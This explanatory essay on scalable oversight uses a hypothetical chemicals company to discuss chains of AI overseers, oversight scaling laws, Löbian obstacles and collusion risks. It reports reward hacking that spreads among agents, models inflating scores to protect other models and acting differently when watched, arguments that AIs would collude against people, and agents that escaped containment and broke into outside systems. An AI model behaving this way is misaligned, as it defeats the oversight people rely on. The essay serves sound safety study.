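Stuart Armstrong proposed a chain of AI overseers in a paper that the Alignment Forum dates to 2007. Announcing the paper to a mailing list in *Chaining God*, Armstrong (2008) admitted that the idea of limited humans guiding a supremely intelligent AI seems ridiculous, but argued that it can be done. People would trust the first AI because they could understand it. Each AI would then check a more intelligent one, in gradual steps up to the most powerful. In a seminar abstract, Armstrong described this as reducing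 the hard problem of making an AI friendly to the somewhat easier problem of trust.

People would still make the moral decisions. Armstrong thought people are hopeless at predicting where a moral rule will lead but good at judging whether they like the result. The top AI would therefore work out the consequences of possible rules, and people would accept or reject them. This is less safe if the AI can choose what to show people, because it could show them one of the siren worlds Armstrong later described.

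A summary on the forum LessWrong lists the drawbacks Armstrong saw in a chain. Builders would have to limit each improvement so that the previous AI could understand it. Supervision at every level would slow development, and anyone who started again would need to begin with an AI that people could understand. The chain would also learn only from present human values, so Armstrong doubted it would lead to anything near the best possible future. He was content to aim for a very good one that people would survive. He also expected the result to be political, because it would depend on what people decided along the way and how.

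Armstrong included a section in the paper on ways he could be wrong and asked readers to add to it. But he claimed that the method would still work if the top AI turned out less intelligent than people hoped. The company would then have a shorter chain and a better overseer than it started with.

### Amplify, then train

Armstrong's chain needs a way to produce each stronger AI. Paul Christiano's proposal, ALBA, produces one by alternating between two steps. Builders first *amplify* a trusted system by giving it more time, more copies of itself or better tools, which makes it more capable but slow. They then use the slow system to score the actions of a new, fast AI during training. If the training works, the new AI acts as the slow system would want, and the builders can amplify it the same way.

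Suppose one of the company's chemists needs an hour to answer a question about a plan, and an AI learns to answer equally well in a second. The AI can answer 3,600 questions in an hour, so it can split the solvent plan into parts and give it the equivalent of about two working years of the chemist's attention. The builders then train another AI to reach in a second the verdict that took the first AI an hour. An hour of the second AI's work equals about 13 million hours of the chemist's, if every question divides cleanly into smaller ones and no accuracy is lost in training. Neither condition is safe to assume, and the experiments by William Saunders and colleagues cast doubt on the first.

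In ALBA, each AI learns to maximise only the score for its next action, even when a lower score now would lead to higher scores later. Any long-term foresight therefore has to come from the overseer that scores its actions.

Armstrong thought the scheme was good in practice but flawed in principle. Suppose the scoring matches what people want in every ordinary situation and in the few strange ones they can think of, and each AI passes it on perfectly to the next. Eventually an AI becomes powerful enough to push the world into situations that nobody considered, where the same scoring has terrible results. The previous AI in the chain will approve because it uses the same scoring, so the chain fails even though no AI's goals have changed.

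Christiano replied that an aligned AI should be trying its best to do what people want, which is different from maximising a fixed score. If people would clearly object to losing meaningful control, an AI that chose a scoring rule leading to that result would already have failed to do its job. He pointed out that he could try to help someone, and avoid disaster, without knowing exactly what they wanted. This is a good answer if training produces an AI that is trying to help, but Christiano acknowledged that a trained system may behave catastrophically in situations unlike its training, which he called a key problem. He also wrote a program, *alba*, to make the scheme precise by running it with mocked-up AIs. Its notes describe the system as theoretical and mention "a number of deal-breaking problems".

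### Guards and escapees

Neither Armstrong nor Christiano estimated how likely a chain is to hold. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, made a first attempt. They treat oversight as a game between a guard and a usually more capable "Houdini" that tries to get past it. Each player has an *Elo rating*, as in chess. If the escapee's rating in the game is d points above the guard's, then

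chance that the guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

The guard wins half the time if the ratings are equal, about 9% of the time if it is 400 points behind, and 91% if it is 400 points ahead.

The researchers then relate skill in a game to general ability, measured by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. They expect three phases. Below some level of ability, a player can't play at all, like a toddler at chess. Above that level, skill rises linearly with ability. Eventually the player can't improve any further, like a perfect player of noughts and crosses. They find all three phases in a counting game where players take turns adding a number from 1 to 4 to a running total, and the first to reach 21 wins.

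They then tested language models in four games closer to real oversight. The last column below gives the estimated success rate of a chain of guards with the best possible number of steps, if the final escapee were 400 points above the first guard in general ability.

| Game | The guard's task | Side that gains more from general ability | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Guard | 51.7% |
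| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | Guard | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | Escapee | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping a fictional company | Guard | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other games mainly because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time. The chain's 51.7% is barely better than that. In the other games, a guard that plays at random almost never wins. The researchers' post, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, reports that success quickly falls towards zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points, except in Debate, where it levels off near 50%.

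The 400-point estimates also extend the fitted lines beyond the data, because the ratings of the models in the study span only 274 points, from 1103 to 1377. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest models didn't get past the weakest guards much more than half the time. More capable models produced more backdoors that worked, but their working backdoors were no harder to spot. A later model better at hiding them could make the estimate too optimistic, while specially trained guards could make it too pessimistic.

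Wargames is the least direct test of real escapes. Each month, the AI and its monitor each proposed five actions to a narrator, also a language model. The narrator wrote the story and decided after five months whether the AI had escaped. In 12% of the games, it introduced a scientist called Dr Anya Sharma, apparently a character from a chat site, for the AI to manipulate. An AI that can write a convincing escape story may not be able to carry out an escape.

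### How many steps?

Let G be the gap in general ability between the first guard and the final escapee, and D the gap between their ratings in the game. The chain covers G in n equal steps, and it fails if any guard loses. If both sides gain one point in the game for each point of general ability, then

chance of success = [1 / (1 + 10^((D − G + G/n)/400))]ⁿ

Lengthening the chain makes each step, G/n, smaller, but it does not change D − G, the escapee's advantage over a guard of the same general ability.

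Suppose the company's optimiser is 800 points above the overseer in general ability, but hiding harm in a plan is so hard that the optimiser is only as good at hiding it as the overseer is at finding it. Then G is 800 and D is 0, and a guard with the same general ability as its opponent would have an 800-point advantage.

| Steps | General gap at each step | Chance of passing each check | Chance that the whole chain succeeds |
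|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 400 | 91% | 83% |
| 5 | 160 | 97.6% | 88% |
| 10 | 80 | 98.4% | 85% |
| 20 | 40 | 98.8% | 78% |

Smaller steps help at first because each guard faces an easier opponent. But in this example the chance of passing a check can't rise above 99%, however small the step, so after about five steps each additional check lowers the chance that the whole chain succeeds. When guards have a very large advantage, Engels and colleagues show that the best number of steps is close to G × ln(10)/400, or about one step for every 174 points of G.

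If hiding harm is easier than finding it, with G still 800 but D at 1,000, one step succeeds about 0.3% of the time and two steps about 0.09%. A guard is more likely than not to lose even to an escapee of its own ability, so each extra step adds another game that the guard will probably lose. Engels and colleagues prove that one step is also best if the two sides are evenly matched at equal ability.

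A chain can therefore only extend an advantage that overseers already have. If the optimiser is better at hiding harm than an equally able overseer is at finding it, the company would do better to change the task than to add overseers. It could, for example, require plans to come with proofs that a program can check, or limit the optimiser to options the company's chemists understand.

The model also assumes that once a guard wins, the AI it was watching becomes a trustworthy guard for the next step. In the games, a guard only finds a fault or votes out a player. Catching an AI in one deception doesn't make it fit to oversee anything, and an AI may still be dishonest if the guard catches nothing. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps, with models they had instructed to deceive, and they acknowledge that steps in a real chain may depend on each other.

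### Chains of training

Other researchers have built actual chains, but to pass on skill rather than to prevent escapes. In *weak-to-strong* training, a strong model learns from a weaker model's judgements. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found that models with 7 billion parameters became better aligned with people's preferences when their supervisor was about the same size than when it had only 1.5 billion, which supports keeping the steps between supervisor and student small.

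But several small steps don't always work better than one large one. Collin Burns and colleagues found that going through intermediate model sizes could help on chess puzzles. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tried this with a method in which a student model learns from a teacher's assessment of the student's own answers. A model with 14 billion parameters reached 77.7% when it learned directly from a teacher with 0.5 billion, but peaked at 76.8% when intermediate models were used. Longer chains ended slightly lower than shorter ones. Training the large model directly on the task, with no weaker teacher, worked better than either approach.

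A chain may do better if each model learns only from the judgements most likely to be right. *Trust Functions* (2026) started with a model of 0.6 billion parameters and used each newly trained model to teach a larger one, going through 4 and 8 billion parameters to 14 billion. On strategy games, the last model scored 39.1 when it learned from all its teacher's answers. When the researchers removed the answers they had reason to distrust at each step of the chain, it scored 48.2, which was better than training on the correct answers. An overseer that can recognise which plans it can't judge well would probably also be a better teacher for its successor.

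The company's successive overseers would also meet situations unlike those in their training. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* that ordinary weak-to-strong training often fails when conditions change, leaving the strong model worse than its weak supervisors. They got results more than 30% better than other methods by combining several supervisors and learning which to rely on. The student wasn't trying to mislead its teacher in any of these experiments, so they are best read as evidence about honest mistakes.

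### The half-life of control

Even a good chain may have to hold many times, because the company will keep replacing its optimiser with a better one. If each round has a probability p of permanent failure, the chance of still having control after k rounds is (1 − p)^k. Engels and colleagues define the *half-life* of control as the time until this chance falls to 50%:

half-life in rounds = log(½) / log(1 − p)

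With a 1% failure rate, the half-life is about 69 rounds, which is nearly six years with monthly rounds and about ten weeks with daily ones. The best chain in the table above fails about 12% of the time, so its half-life is fewer than six rounds.

Engels and colleagues compare oversight with nuclear reactors. The US standard for reactors allows less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year. At that rate, the half-life would be about 6,900 years. The directors could also lengthen the half-life by having fewer rounds, for instance by keeping an optimiser that works well instead of replacing it whenever a better one appears.

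### Are the steps independent?

Multiplying the steps' chances of success gives the chain's chance of success only if each is the chance that a step succeeds given that all earlier steps did. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same formula for a chain of language-model agents. If each of d agents makes an error with probability v, the chain fails with probability 1 − (1 − v)^d. The formula assumes that errors are independent, that all agents have the same error rate, and that no agent corrects an earlier mistake. Models from the same family often share biases, which makes their errors correlated.

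This formula can overstate the risk when checks share faults. Ten independent checks that each fail 1% of the time have a 9.6% chance of at least one failure, but if all ten always fail together, the chance is only 1%. Shared faults do much more harm when several overseers are supposed to catch each other's mistakes on the same plan.

The chain does worse than the formula predicts if damage builds up unnoticed. Suppose the first check has a 1% chance of failing, but each new overseer is slightly less reliable than the last, so the chance rises by one percentage point at every step. Ten checks then all succeed 57% of the time, compared with 90% if the chance stayed at 1%. Tests of the first overseer would not reveal this decline.

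The directors might also be wrong about how safe a single step is. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a chain in which each generation of AI agents does the research that shows whether the next is safe. They argue that even if the agents aren't *scheming*, or covertly pursuing a hidden goal, they could mistakenly certify a successor that is. Researchers can't measure alignment directly, because they can't safely give an AI the chance to do serious harm and see what happens. Someone has to judge what indirect tests prove, and an agent trained to win people's approval will tend to make the mistakes that people miss. It may also make mistakes no human would think of, such as putting "scheming_test" in a file's name and so revealing the test to the AI it is testing.

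Bowkis and colleagues also worry about how the agents combine their evidence. Suppose the directors initially think there is a 10% chance that the next overseer is scheming. Ten research papers each describe a test that an honest AI always passes and a schemer passes half the time, and the candidate passes all ten. If the tests are independent, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.01%. But suppose all ten papers rely on the same theory of how AIs behave, and the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, in which case a schemer passes every test. The chance of scheming is then about 1.1%, a hundred times as high, even though the results reported in every paper are correct.

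Scientists have often corrected shared mistakes of this kind. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and new theory led the field to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues point out that people may not get the same chance here, because the evidence that a safety assessment was wrong could be a catastrophe.

Adding judges above the company's overseer wouldn't help much if they all worked from its reports. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) proves that if each judge sees only what the one below passes on, no later judge can have more information than an earlier one. If the overseer's report leaves out the solvent's breakdown product, the judges above can't recover it, so each judge needs its own access to the plan.

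### Small errors that add up

Every certificate could also be nearly right while the chain went badly wrong. Suppose each new overseer gives contaminated water 2% less weight than the previous one, and the certifier accepts any difference up to 3%. Every overseer passes, but after 35 generations the weight has fallen by about half. If the errors were equally likely to go either way, they would partly cancel, and the typical change would be only about 12%. But the company has a reason to prefer overseers that approve more profitable plans, so the errors might mostly go in one direction.

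*SAHOO* (2026), a method for monitoring AIs that repeatedly improve themselves, therefore measures drift from the original model instead of from the previous version. With the same 3% limit, the company would notice the problem in the second generation, when the weight was nearly 4% below the original.

The company can make this comparison only on questions the original overseer could answer, but the later overseers are there to answer harder ones. A strict limit on total change could also stop an overseer from learning something it needs to know, such as that the solvent's breakdown product is a pollutant. If Armstrong was right about ALBA, an overseer with no drift at all could still become dangerous once it was powerful enough.

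### Proving that a successor is sound

Small risks at each step add up over a long chain, so some researchers looked for a way to certify successors without adding a new risk each time. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied AIs that approve a successor only with something like a mathematical proof. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that introduced their paper, Yudkowsky explained that testing an AI on sample problems leaves some chance of a disastrous mistake at each change. With proofs, the risk doesn't add up in this way, because if the axioms are true, an AI can rely on a thousand proofs as safely as on one.

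But an AI that works this way may be unable to approve a successor as good at logic as itself. Suppose the company's overseer uses a formal system T, a set of axioms and rules powerful enough for ordinary arithmetic, and allows an action only if T proves it safe. It considers a successor that follows the same rule but finds proofs much faster. The overseer can't check all the successor's future decisions in advance, or it wouldn't need the successor. It has to reason in general that whatever T proves safe really is safe. To do this, T would have to prove, for every statement φ,

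if T proves φ, then φ is true

The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that T can prove "if T proves this statement, then it is true" only for statements that T can already prove. If T could prove this for every statement, it would therefore prove that the solvent is harmless and also that it is poisonous. So a system that doesn't contradict itself can't prove that everything it proves is true, a limit known as the *Löbian obstacle*.

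The overseer could approve a successor that relied on weaker axioms, because stronger axioms can sometimes be used to prove that weaker ones are sound. But then each generation could prove less than the one before, even though the chain is meant to reach more capable systems.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways round the obstacle for some idealised agents, but left the problem open for agents that deal in probabilities. A commenter on the post objected that people might build AI in so many different ways that work on one abstract model would probably prove irrelevant. Yudkowsky replied that even a flawed formal model lets researchers state exactly what they can't yet do. In the post itself, he had argued that a description of a perfect chess player with unlimited computing power is a long way from Deep Blue, but that anyone who couldn't give even that description would have no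 hope of building a real chess program. These are reasonable defences of starting with a simple model, but they don't give the company a method it can use.

Later work mostly gives up the demand for proof. Armstrong noticed in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) built on this in *Understanding Trust*. They call a property of an agent *tiling* if the agent has no motive to change it. They prove that, under certain assumptions, an agent never prefers to modify itself if it always takes the action it would have wanted to commit to in advance. In the most realistic version of their result, the agent doesn't have to predict its own later choices. An overseer that certifies a more capable successor is in the same position, since it can't predict what the successor will do.

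The assumptions are strong. Each modification can change the agent's response to only one situation. The agent must also know how good its best future choice will be before it knows what that choice is, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you find it. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes the second assumption by allowing the agent some error. The error carries over into the result without growing, but it has to shrink towards zero as the agent learns. Whether it shrinks could matter a lot in a chain. If every generation added an error of 1%, the total would keep growing, but if the first error were 1% and each later one were half the one before, the total would never exceed 2%.

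A stable agent also isn't necessarily a good one. A profit maximiser could meet all the conditions and go on maximising profit forever, so the company would still have to get the first overseer's values right.

Builders of self-improving AI currently rely on tests rather than on either kind of proof. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues describe coding agents that edit their own code and keep the changes that lead to high scores on programming tests. They found that an agent's score is an imperfect guide to its potential for further improvement. The company would have a similar difficulty with its overseers, because a good record at checking plans doesn't show that an overseer will choose its successor well.

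## Will the overseer stay independent of the system it watches?

An overseer with a good record of checking plans is of little use if it fails on the same plans as the optimiser. The company needs it to object when the optimiser is mistaken or is pursuing profit at someone else's expense. The overseer can lose the independence to do this in four ways, and each leaves different evidence.

| How independence is lost | What happens with the solvent | Evidence that would reveal it |
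|---|---|---|
| Shared blind spot | Both AIs learned from the same texts that the breakdown product is harmless | On questions with known answers, the two make the same mistakes more often than chance would explain |
| Persuasion | The overseer thinks the plan is too risky until it reads the optimiser's case for it | The verdict changes with the optimiser's presentation while the facts stay the same |
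| Collusion | The overseer sees the danger but approves, because it gains if the optimiser succeeds | The overseer catches a fault in another system's plan but passes the same fault in the optimiser's |
| An overseer that was never aligned | The overseer has had aims of its own from the start and approves whatever serves them | Its decisions get worse when it believes nobody will check them, whichever system it is watching |

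Directors who worry about any of these might install several overseers and let any one of them block a plan. This helps much more if the overseers fail on different plans than if they fail on the same ones.

### Many overseers, one blind spot

Suppose each overseer misses 10% of harmful plans. If three overseers make their mistakes independently, all three miss a harmful plan 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time. Now suppose they also share a fault, such as the same wrong belief about bacteria, that blinds all three to 5% of harmful plans. If they still miss 10% of the others independently, the share that gets past all of them is

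0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.05095

or about 5.1%, which is 51 times as many.

| Overseers | Harmful plans missed, no shared fault | Harmful plans missed, 5% shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 5.0% |

However many overseers the company adds, they will still miss at least 5% of harmful plans because of their shared fault. Two overseers whose shared fault covers only 1% of harmful plans would miss about 2%, which is better than ten overseers with the larger fault could do. Adding overseers also increases false alarms. If each wrongly blocks 5% of harmless plans, independently of the others, three overseers together block 14% and ten block 40%.

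The optimiser's search makes a shared fault more dangerous. Suppose the optimiser considers 20 harmful plans of unrelated kinds. The chance that at least one could pass all three overseers is about 2% if the overseers are independent, but about 65% if they have the shared fault.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often language models share mistakes. Their method builds on an older formula, which takes the share of questions that two models both get right or both get wrong and corrects it for chance:

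similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose the overseer and the optimiser each answer 90% of a set of old chemistry questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would be both right or both wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the questions. If the real figure is 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. They are then both wrong on 5.5% of the questions, compared with 1% if their mistakes were unrelated. Goel and colleagues' measure also takes into account whether two models choose the same wrong answer, and how confident they are.

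The researchers had nine models judge 39 models on 8,707 exam questions. The judges had no answer key, so they marked each written answer right or wrong from their own knowledge. Every judge tended to give higher scores to models that resembled it, and the correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84. For example, a large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a large Llama model right 67% of the time. But on a multiple-choice version of the exam, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model scored 51%.

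Some of this is fair, because accurate models resemble accurate judges and also deserve higher scores. When the researchers allowed for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. They did not prove that similarity causes the higher scores. To do that, they would need to make a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable. But similarity could raise scores, because a judge that believes the breakdown product is harmless will mark that answer right.

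The company could buy its overseer and its optimiser from different developers, but this may not be enough to make them independent. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped, and harder questions explained little of the trend. These models are now well behind the best, so the trend may have changed, but the directors shouldn't assume that it has.

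They could instead measure the overlap in mistakes on questions from their own field, and choose the overseer that shares the fewest with the optimiser. It needn't be the strongest one. On exam questions, Gorbett and Jana found that a checker from a different model family could be useful without being more capable. The company can add more diversity with checkers that aren't language models, such as a program that tests the arithmetic or a chemist who samples the wells.

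Diversity also helps when one model trains another, as in a chain of overseers. Goel and colleagues tested 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. The strong student in a pair improved more on tasks where its mistakes differed from its weak supervisor's.

### Cheating that spreads

An overseer may start with different views from the optimiser and lose them as it reads the optimiser's work. It then has the same difficulty as a weak judge in a debate between strong AIs. In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, Holden Karnofsky compares such a judge to an eight-year-old trying to tell which of two adults is lying.

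AI agents can also influence each other without any argument. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them using one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent got a programming problem with one incorrect test, which every correct program failed. Agents were told to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task properly, and not to write code just to satisfy the test.

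Only 7% of agents working alone broke this rule. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' programs. When the record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A teammate's example influenced agents more than any recommendation did. In one experiment, 54 of 84 agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 53 of 84 did so when the teammate also endorsed it in a chat.

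Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, with one planted cheater in each. Every agent could see the work of six neighbours, and none of the work was marked as accepted. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This is weaker evidence than the team experiments, because Vaid did not assign cheating neighbours at random, whereas several of the team experiments changed only the record. On a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule.

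Vaid's one experiment with an overseer is more encouraging than the results for agents doing the work. An AI reviewer using the same model as the workers approved only 1 of 172 cheats, so a model that often cheats when doing a job can still recognise cheating when asked to look for it. But 34% of the workers who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated, even though the reviewer had rejected it in nearly every case. If the company's gate blocks a harmful plan, it should probably also prevent other agents from seeing the plan.

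Models differ a lot in how easily they follow a bad example. In 84 cases, Claude Opus 5.5 saw a cheat that had been accepted, and it reported the faulty test every time. But Vaid notes that other researchers found an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did, so the directors would have to test the model they plan to use.

Vaid's results support two precautions. The company should start a fresh copy of the overseer for each plan. Among agents that stayed in the same conversation after seeing an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't seen one. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. Overseers should also raise their objections before anyone accepts a plan. After an honest agent posted a warning, 20% of agents still cheated if the cheat had no label, and 82% did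 if it was already marked as accepted in the record.

An overseer should change its mind when the optimiser offers good evidence, so a changed verdict isn't always a sign of lost independence. The company could test the overseer's independence with old plans whose results the company knows. The overseer would judge some plans from the optimiser's own argument and others from a plain list of the facts in that argument. If it is less accurate when it reads the argument, the optimiser is misleading it.

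### Would the two AIs collude?

An overseer might also approve a harmful plan knowingly. As Bengio mentioned, AI models sometimes protect each other from shutdown. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that researchers including Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song found models doing this, for example by inflating the scores of a model that performed poorly. Some pretended to grade accurately when they thought people were watching. Their instructions didn't mention protecting other models.

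Eliezer Yudkowsky expects much more capable AIs to cooperate deliberately. If 20 AIs far smarter than people could all do better by working together than by betraying each other, he thinks it would be arrogant to assume that people could turn them against one another. Even if people arranged the incentives carefully, the AIs could find an option nobody had considered.

Yudkowsky's argument doesn't require the AIs to share a goal. Suppose the overseer and the optimiser each value full control at 100, their present position at 10 and failure at 0. If they took control together and tossed a coin for it, each would expect 50, so both would prefer to try if the chance of success was above 10/50, or 20%. Exactly opposite goals would rule out this bargain, because any gain for one AI would be a loss for the other, but Yudkowsky doubts that anyone could train AIs to have such goals with current methods.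 He also thinks that very capable AIs could predict each other's reasoning well enough to cooperate without a formal agreement. People couldn't join in, because they can't predict the AIs as well.

Others replied that an AI with unusual goals could just as easily side with people against another AI. An AI caught deceiving people may also lose everything, so each member of a conspiracy has a reason to confess before the others do. These replies are good if people still have enough power to reward the AI that confesses and punish the rest.

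Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about advanced AI, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) and again in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) that people can make collusion among AI systems very difficult. Collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that communicate freely, deal with each other repeatedly and can succeed even if one of them drops out. Drexler would use many systems with different training histories, information and tasks, and reward some of them for finding fault with others. The systems would communicate only through a few limited channels and keep no memory of earlier cases. He points out that engineers have reasons besides safety to build systems this way, because competing proposals and varied critics improve the results.

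Suppose each overseer would join a conspiracy with probability 90%, and a single honest report would defeat it. If ten overseers decide independently, the chance that all of them join is about 35%, and with 50 overseers it is about 0.5%. If they reason so similarly that they all make the same decision, the chance stays at 90% however many there are. As with shared blind spots, the variety among overseers matters more than their number.

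Drexler assumes that builders can make the systems really different and control what information each one gets. He also assumes that people will be able to recognise an honest report and act on it. He allows that the systems may be intelligent, but objects to treating every capable system as a mind with ambitions. A system that answers one question and keeps no memory of it may have nothing to gain from a conspiracy. Yudkowsky assumes that the AIs have lasting goals and can predict each other well enough to reach the same decision despite their differences.

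Yudkowsky and Drexler disagree less about weaker systems. Yudkowsky accepts that people might keep fairly weak AIs from cooperating, but asks how this would protect anyone from the stronger AIs that somebody builds six months later. Drexler proposes using the weaker systems to design and test defences before the stronger ones arrive. Yudkowsky also thinks an AI that thinks only about a narrow engineering problem is safer than a group of AIs that look for each other's deceptions, because the group has to become good at reasoning about deception. The company's design has this drawback too, because the overseer must know how a plan could hide harm, and that knowledge would be dangerous if the overseer turned out not to be aligned.

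Nobody has tested either position on AIs far smarter than people, but evidence from current models gives some support to both. Goel and colleagues' results suggest that models don't automatically become more diverse as they improve, so builders would have to deliberately create the differences Drexler relies on. Vaid's agents influenced each other through a shared record, the sort of channel Drexler would restrict.

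Drexler's precautions are worth taking with today's systems, partly because they also reduce shared blind spots and the spread of bad examples. But they don't fit the arrangement the directors first considered, in which one overseer deals with one optimiser day after day. Some people who accept his argument for large, carefully designed groups still expect two unrestricted superintelligent systems to collude.

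The company could also reward the overseer for finding problems, as Karnofsky suggests for AIs that audit the work of other AIs. For computer security, he imagines several AIs that each earn rewards for finding weaknesses the others have overlooked. An AI that kept quiet about a weakness would lose the reward and couldn't be sure that the others would keep quiet too. The company would still have to check the auditors' complaints, because rewarding every complaint would give them a reason to raise false alarms.

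The directors could test for collusion by planting the same faults in plans from different sources. Suppose the overseer catches 90 of 100 faults when it believes the plans come from a stranger, but only 60 of 100 when it believes they come from the optimiser. Lack of ability couldn't explain the difference. The overseer might be colluding or might trust the optimiser too much, but in either case the company should replace it.

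### Who oversees the overseer?

None of these precautions makes an overseer aligned. An overseer that was never aligned could be completely independent of the optimiser and still work against the directors.

Researchers and officials from 13 countries met in Singapore in May 2026 and described the unverified alignment of overseer AIs as a core gap in research on how less capable systems can supervise more capable ones. The problem is growing because AI developers now use AI for much of their safety testing and oversight, which makes it harder for them to tell whether the process works.

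If the directors install another AI to watch the overseer, they must also decide whether to trust that one. The second AI helps only if the two are unlikely to be misaligned for the same reason. Suppose, as before, that an overseer has a 0.7 chance of being aligned. Using three overseers from unrelated training methods could raise the chance that at least one is aligned to as much as 1 − 0.3³, or 97.3%, while using three copies of the same model would leave it at 70%. A single aligned overseer with a veto can stop a plan that the others approve, provided it recognises the harm. But the misaligned overseers would have vetoes too, and could use them to block useful plans.

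Testing the overseer gives the directors limited reassurance. If they plant 300 harmful plans and it blocks them all, they can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of plans like those. This is good evidence against a common blind spot, but weaker evidence that the overseer is aligned, because a misaligned one might recognise the planted plans as tests or, like the optimiser, behave well until misbehaving is worth the risk.

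At some point, the directors need evidence that doesn't depend on another AI's judgement. For payment limits, they can rely on a short program that people have read and verified. To check the groundwater, they can pay a laboratory with no connection to either AI to sample the wells, then compare its results with the overseer's forecasts. They would have to start with forecasts about leaks and spills, because these show up within weeks.

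## What has happened where AI systems already oversee other AI systems?

AI developers already use AI systems to watch other AI systems, because people can't read everything a fast system does. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research body, describes the practice in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Typically, one leading AI agent reviews another's actions and the reasoning text the other agent writes while planning them.

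These cases differ from the chemicals company's in two ways. The monitored models aren't pure utility maximisers, and often refuse to misbehave even when asked. Also, nobody has shown that the monitors are aligned. Developers presume they are, though AISI points out that developers can't yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended. A good record with today's models is therefore only modest evidence that the company's pair of AIs would be safe, but failures are more informative because a real profit maximiser would probably be harder to monitor.

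### Google DeepMind's case for AI judges

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) explain Google DeepMind's reasoning in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They see no fundamental obstacle to AI surpassing human ability. Supervision gets harder as the capability gap widens, especially when the system works at machine scale and speed, so they don't rely on human overseers alone for sufficiently powerful systems. They also find it plausible that AI will speed up AI research. If it does, people would have very little time to notice a new problem, and AI might have to take on more of the safety work.

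Shah and colleagues plan only for systems as good as the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leave the new risks of superintelligence for later. They also assume that ability won't jump suddenly, so that developers can test each generation of safeguards before they need the next. Their plan is less ambitious than building a chain of overseers that reaches a superintelligence.

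Shah and colleagues want oversight that developers could quickly add to the way they already train models, in case powerful AI arrives by 2030. The first line of defence is better oversight during training. The second is designed for the case where training has failed. Developers treat the AI as an untrusted insider, limit what it can access, and use a monitor to watch what it does. Shah and colleagues expect monitoring to benefit as AI improves, because the monitor can improve too.

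They also warn against using that monitor to train the system it watches, because the system might learn to hide its bad behaviour rather than stop it. For example, if the company rewarded its optimiser for avoiding the overseer's objections, the optimiser could learn to hide the problems in its plans from the overseer. The company still needs a judge for training, so it would have to keep at least one other judge out of training.

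### Two pauses at OpenAI

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, an OpenAI research model bypassed the controls meant to keep it off the internet. It then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Until then, OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every training run in which a model used tools.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a wider system. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything worrying to AI investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those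 teams to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, while it strengthened these safeguards.

The improvements made after the Hugging Face break-in weren't strong enough to prevent a further escape in September, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) says that on 20 September an agent in training found a gap in its containment and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitor noticed within 15 minutes, and a person began to look into it three minutes later, but the work didn't stop until 2.5 hours had passed. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

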